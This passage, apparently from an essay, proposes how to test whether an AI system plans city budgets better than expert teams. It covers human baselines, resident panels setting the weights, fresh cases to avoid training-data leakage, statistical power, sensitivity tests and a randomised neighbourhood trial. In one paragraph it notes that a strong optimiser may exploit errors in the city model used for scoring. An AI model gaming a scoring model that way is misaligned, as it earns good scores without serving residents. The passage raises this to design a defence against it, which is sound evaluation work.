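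The results must include failures. METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, which METR estimates from successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In a budget test, teams and AI runs that run out of time or submit an illegal budget should stay in the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

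A city may care more about whether AI would help its own staff. To test that, it could borrow the design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them all the same programming task, with eight hours to work on it. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Random assignment matters because the most capable teams might otherwise choose the better tool.

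### Let outsiders set the weights

People outside both teams should decide how much weight each objective gets, because a team that sets the weights can choose ones that suit the plan it already has. Suppose the AI's budget scores 70 for services and 50 for fairness, and the experts' budget scores 60 and 65. The AI wins if services get more than 60% of the weight, and the experts win if services get less.

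The test should ask people about specific exchanges, such as how many extra days' wait for a social worker they would accept in return for one more mile of repaired road. Asking them to give "fairness" a number out of ten is not much use, because they may have different amounts of fairness in mind. As Boston's families found, people may not know what they value until they see a plan, so the panel should look at some practice budgets, revise its weights, and then fix them before the real plans arrive.

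The organisers should use several panels, since any two might reasonably disagree, and report who wins under each panel's weights. They should also report how often one side's plan is Pareto-dominant, meaning at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, because that result does not depend on the weights.

### Use cases nobody has seen

City budgets and the news about what went wrong with them are public, so a language model may have read both and could avoid a mistake by remembering it. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

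The organisers should build new cases from unpublished forecasts, draw them at random from a defined range, and keep some back for later models. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of tests relied at least partly on material that was easy to get, and they illustrate the risk with an exam that bans calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence that a student can do harder sums. Similarly, results from a city with unusually tidy records would be a poor guide to other cities.

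Everyone should get the same practice cases, including whoever writes the script. In the simulated software company, only the script had any practice.

### Repeat the runs and allow for luck

If two planners are equally good, each has an even chance of winning any given case. Ten cases have 1,024 possible sequences of wins and losses, and the AI wins seven or more in 176 of them, or 17%, so a 7–3 score is weak evidence that the AI is better. The champion's Stratego match had 16 decided games, and an equally good player would win at least 15 of them only about 0.03% of the time (17 sequences out of 65,536).

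Testing more models makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If ten models are all equal to the experts and their results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one wins seven or more cases out of ten. So the organisers should name the model they are testing before they start.

A small test can also miss a real advantage. The table assumes that the organisers want less than a 5% chance of declaring an equal system the winner.

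| Number of cases | Wins needed | Chance that a system which truly wins 70% of cases gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 40 | 26 | 81% |

The test has to use different cases. Running the AI ten times on one case shows how much its plans vary, but those runs still count as one case.

Repeated runs are still necessary because an AI system's decisions can vary from run to run. In the beer game, for example, AI agents added variation to their own orders, an effect called agent bullwhip. A city adopts one budget, so it needs to know how bad an unlucky one could be. If 5% of an AI system's budgets break the law, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include no illegal budget. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The organisers should report the worst result alongside the mean, and compare worst results only between equal numbers of plans,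 because the worst of ten will usually be worse than the worst of three.

### Follow the results for long enough

A test that stopped after a year would give some bad budgets good scores. Suppose a city saves £2 million by not cleaning its drains, and flooding costs it £1 million a year from the third year. The city is £2 million better off after one year but £1 million worse off after five.

Until real results come in, the scores have to come from a model of the city, and a strong optimiser may exploit the model's errors. One remedy is for two separate groups to each build a model, one for the planners to use and the other for the organisers to score the plans on. A plan that does well on the first model and badly on the second probably relies on an error in the first.

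### Add variables, then objectives

With these precautions, the experiment could show who plans better, but not whether the number of variables explains the difference. To test that, the organisers should repeat the task with 5, 10, 20 and 40 decision variables, using the same city each time. In the smallest version, planners set the totals for five departments, and all the budget lines within a department rise or fall together. In the largest, they set 40 lines separately. Some lines should affect one another's results, as when more home care reduces the need for care home places. Otherwise planners could set each line almost independently, and adding lines would make the task longer without making it much harder.

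Planners with finer control can reach better budgets, so the raw scores are not comparable between versions. The organisers can instead calculate how much of the possible improvement each planner achieved:

share = (planner's score − script's score) / (best known score − script's score).

If the script scores 50, the planner 66 and the best known budget 70, the planner closes 16/20, or 80%, of the gap between the script and the best known budget. The best known budget may come from any source, including a solver that runs for several days.

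The important result is how the AI's lead over the expert teams changes. Here are two invented sets of results, in percentage points of that share.

| | 5 lines | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing lead | 1 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Steady lead | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

If AI copes better with many variables, its lead should grow as variables are added. A steady lead would mean the AI is still the better planner, but for some other reason, such as a better understanding of how the city works.

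Doubling the number of lines may not make the task harder by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similarly uneven pattern in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. It therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. The budget test should report results for each size separately instead of fitting one trend.

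Next, the organisers keep 20 budget lines and increase the number of objectives from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. Each planner submits five budgets without seeing the weights, and the organisers then use each panel's weights to pick the best of the five. If the planners knew the weights, a solver could combine all 40 objectives into one score and the test would be fairly routine. With the weights hidden, a planner does well by finding compromises that suit people with different priorities. Pareto dominance will rarely show which of two plans is better, because with so many objectives hardly any plan beats another on all of them.

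Running the test again without tools can show whether the language model itself does the weighing or calls a program to do it.

### Change one fact at a time

A planner can receive 40 facts and use only three. To find out which facts the planner uses, the organisers change one, keep everything else the same, and ask for a new plan, much as policy-capturing studies do with human experts. If the forecast number of children in care rises by a fifth, for example, the new plan should normally move money towards children's services. If the plans never change in response to a relevant variable, the planner is not weighing it.

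A language model's plans vary even when nothing has changed, so the test needs several runs before and after each change. Suppose the AI gives children's services £50 million on average before a change and £54 million after it, and that identical runs typically differ from their average by £3 million. With one run before and one after, the £4 million difference could easily be chance. With ten runs before and ten after, it is three times the standard error (the typical error in the difference between the two averages), so it is unlikely to be chance. However, if the organisers test 40 facts at the usual 5% threshold, about two will appear to matter even if none does.

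Sometimes a change should leave the plan as it is, for example because the law already fixes the amount for children's services or because the change is too small to affect the best plan. The organisers can use the solver to find out which changes should move money, and in which direction. They should also include some changes that should make no difference, such as renaming the city or reordering the budget lines.

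A planner can respond to every single-fact change without understanding how the facts interact. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up 40 weighted numbers would respond to a change in any of them. Passing this test is therefore a minimum requirement, and the organisers still have to judge the plan's quality from the other scores. To test whether a planner understands interactions, they need to change two facts at once. Since 40 facts make 780 pairs, they would have to test a sample.

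### A trial on one city's budget

The test could use a hypothetical city that spends £600 million a year on 40 budget lines. The city must balance its budget, meet the legal minimum for each service, and change no line by more than 15% in a year. The five main objectives are shorter waits for social care, less homelessness, better roads, wider bus coverage and higher incomes for the poorest fifth of residents. Versions of the test with more objectives add others, such as air quality and library visits. Three panels of residents set the weights for the objectives.

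The organisers write 40 cases based on the city's unpublished forecasts, including a cut in national funding, a flood and a sudden rise in the number of pupils. Each case has seven versions: four of different sizes with five objectives, and three with 20 lines and 10, 20 or 40 objectives. Twenty teams of four people with experience of public finance each take 14 of the resulting 280 tasks, two from every version, and never see the same case twice. Each team has a solver, a member who can program it, and a day for each task.

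This comes to 1,120 working days. At £600 a day it would cost £672,000, or about 0.1% of one year's budget. The AI system gets the same documents, solver and one-day limit, and runs ten times on each task. One run, chosen in advance, counts towards the wins, and the organisers use all ten for the mean, the spread and the worst result. The human plans come from only 20 teams, so the analysis has to allow for some teams being stronger than others.

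A finance department normally has much longer than a day to prepare a budget. After the 40 cases, the city's own department should therefore prepare the next real budget on its usual schedule, while the AI system works on the same budget over the same months. The panels can compare the two plans to find problems, but a single case can't settle who is better.

The city also needs some real outcomes. It can't adopt two budgets at once, but it can split part of one between the two plans. Suppose it has 80 neighbourhoods and spends £30 million a year on their parks, youth clubs and street repairs. The organisers match the neighbourhoods in 40 pairs by income and size. In each pair, a coin toss decides which neighbourhood follows the AI's plan and which follows the experts', with the same amount of money per resident. Inspectors who don't know which plan each neighbourhood followed measure the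 results for five years. Some effects will spill over because people use parks in other neighbourhoods, which would make the two plans look more alike than they are.

Before the trial begins, the organisers should publish how they will interpret the results. For the main comparison, they could use the version with 40 lines and five objectives.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The AI wins at least 26 of 40 cases under all three panels' weights, and its lead grows with the number of lines | Strong support for the claim about decision variables |
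| The AI wins by about the same margin at every size | AI plans better, but not because it handles more variables |
| The AI's lead shrinks as lines are added, or the experts overtake it | Evidence against the claim |
| The solver or the script does as well as the AI | Evidence against any special advantage of AI |
| The AI's plans ignore many changes that should move money | Evidence against the idea that it weighs all the variables |
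| The AI wins under one panel's weights and loses under another's | No overall winner, because the answer depends on what people value |
| The AI wins the 40 cases but does better in only about half of the neighbourhood pairs | No sign that the advantage carries over to real services |

An AI that truly wins 70% of the time would still win fewer than 26 cases in about one trial in five, so a result below 26 would not prove that the two sides are equal. A clear win would support the claim only for this city's budget and the number of lines tested. To show that AI can balance dozens of conflicting objectives, its lead would also have to grow in the versions with 10, 20 and 40 objectives. To count as the better strategist, it would have to win the round in which nobody tells the planners what the objectives are.
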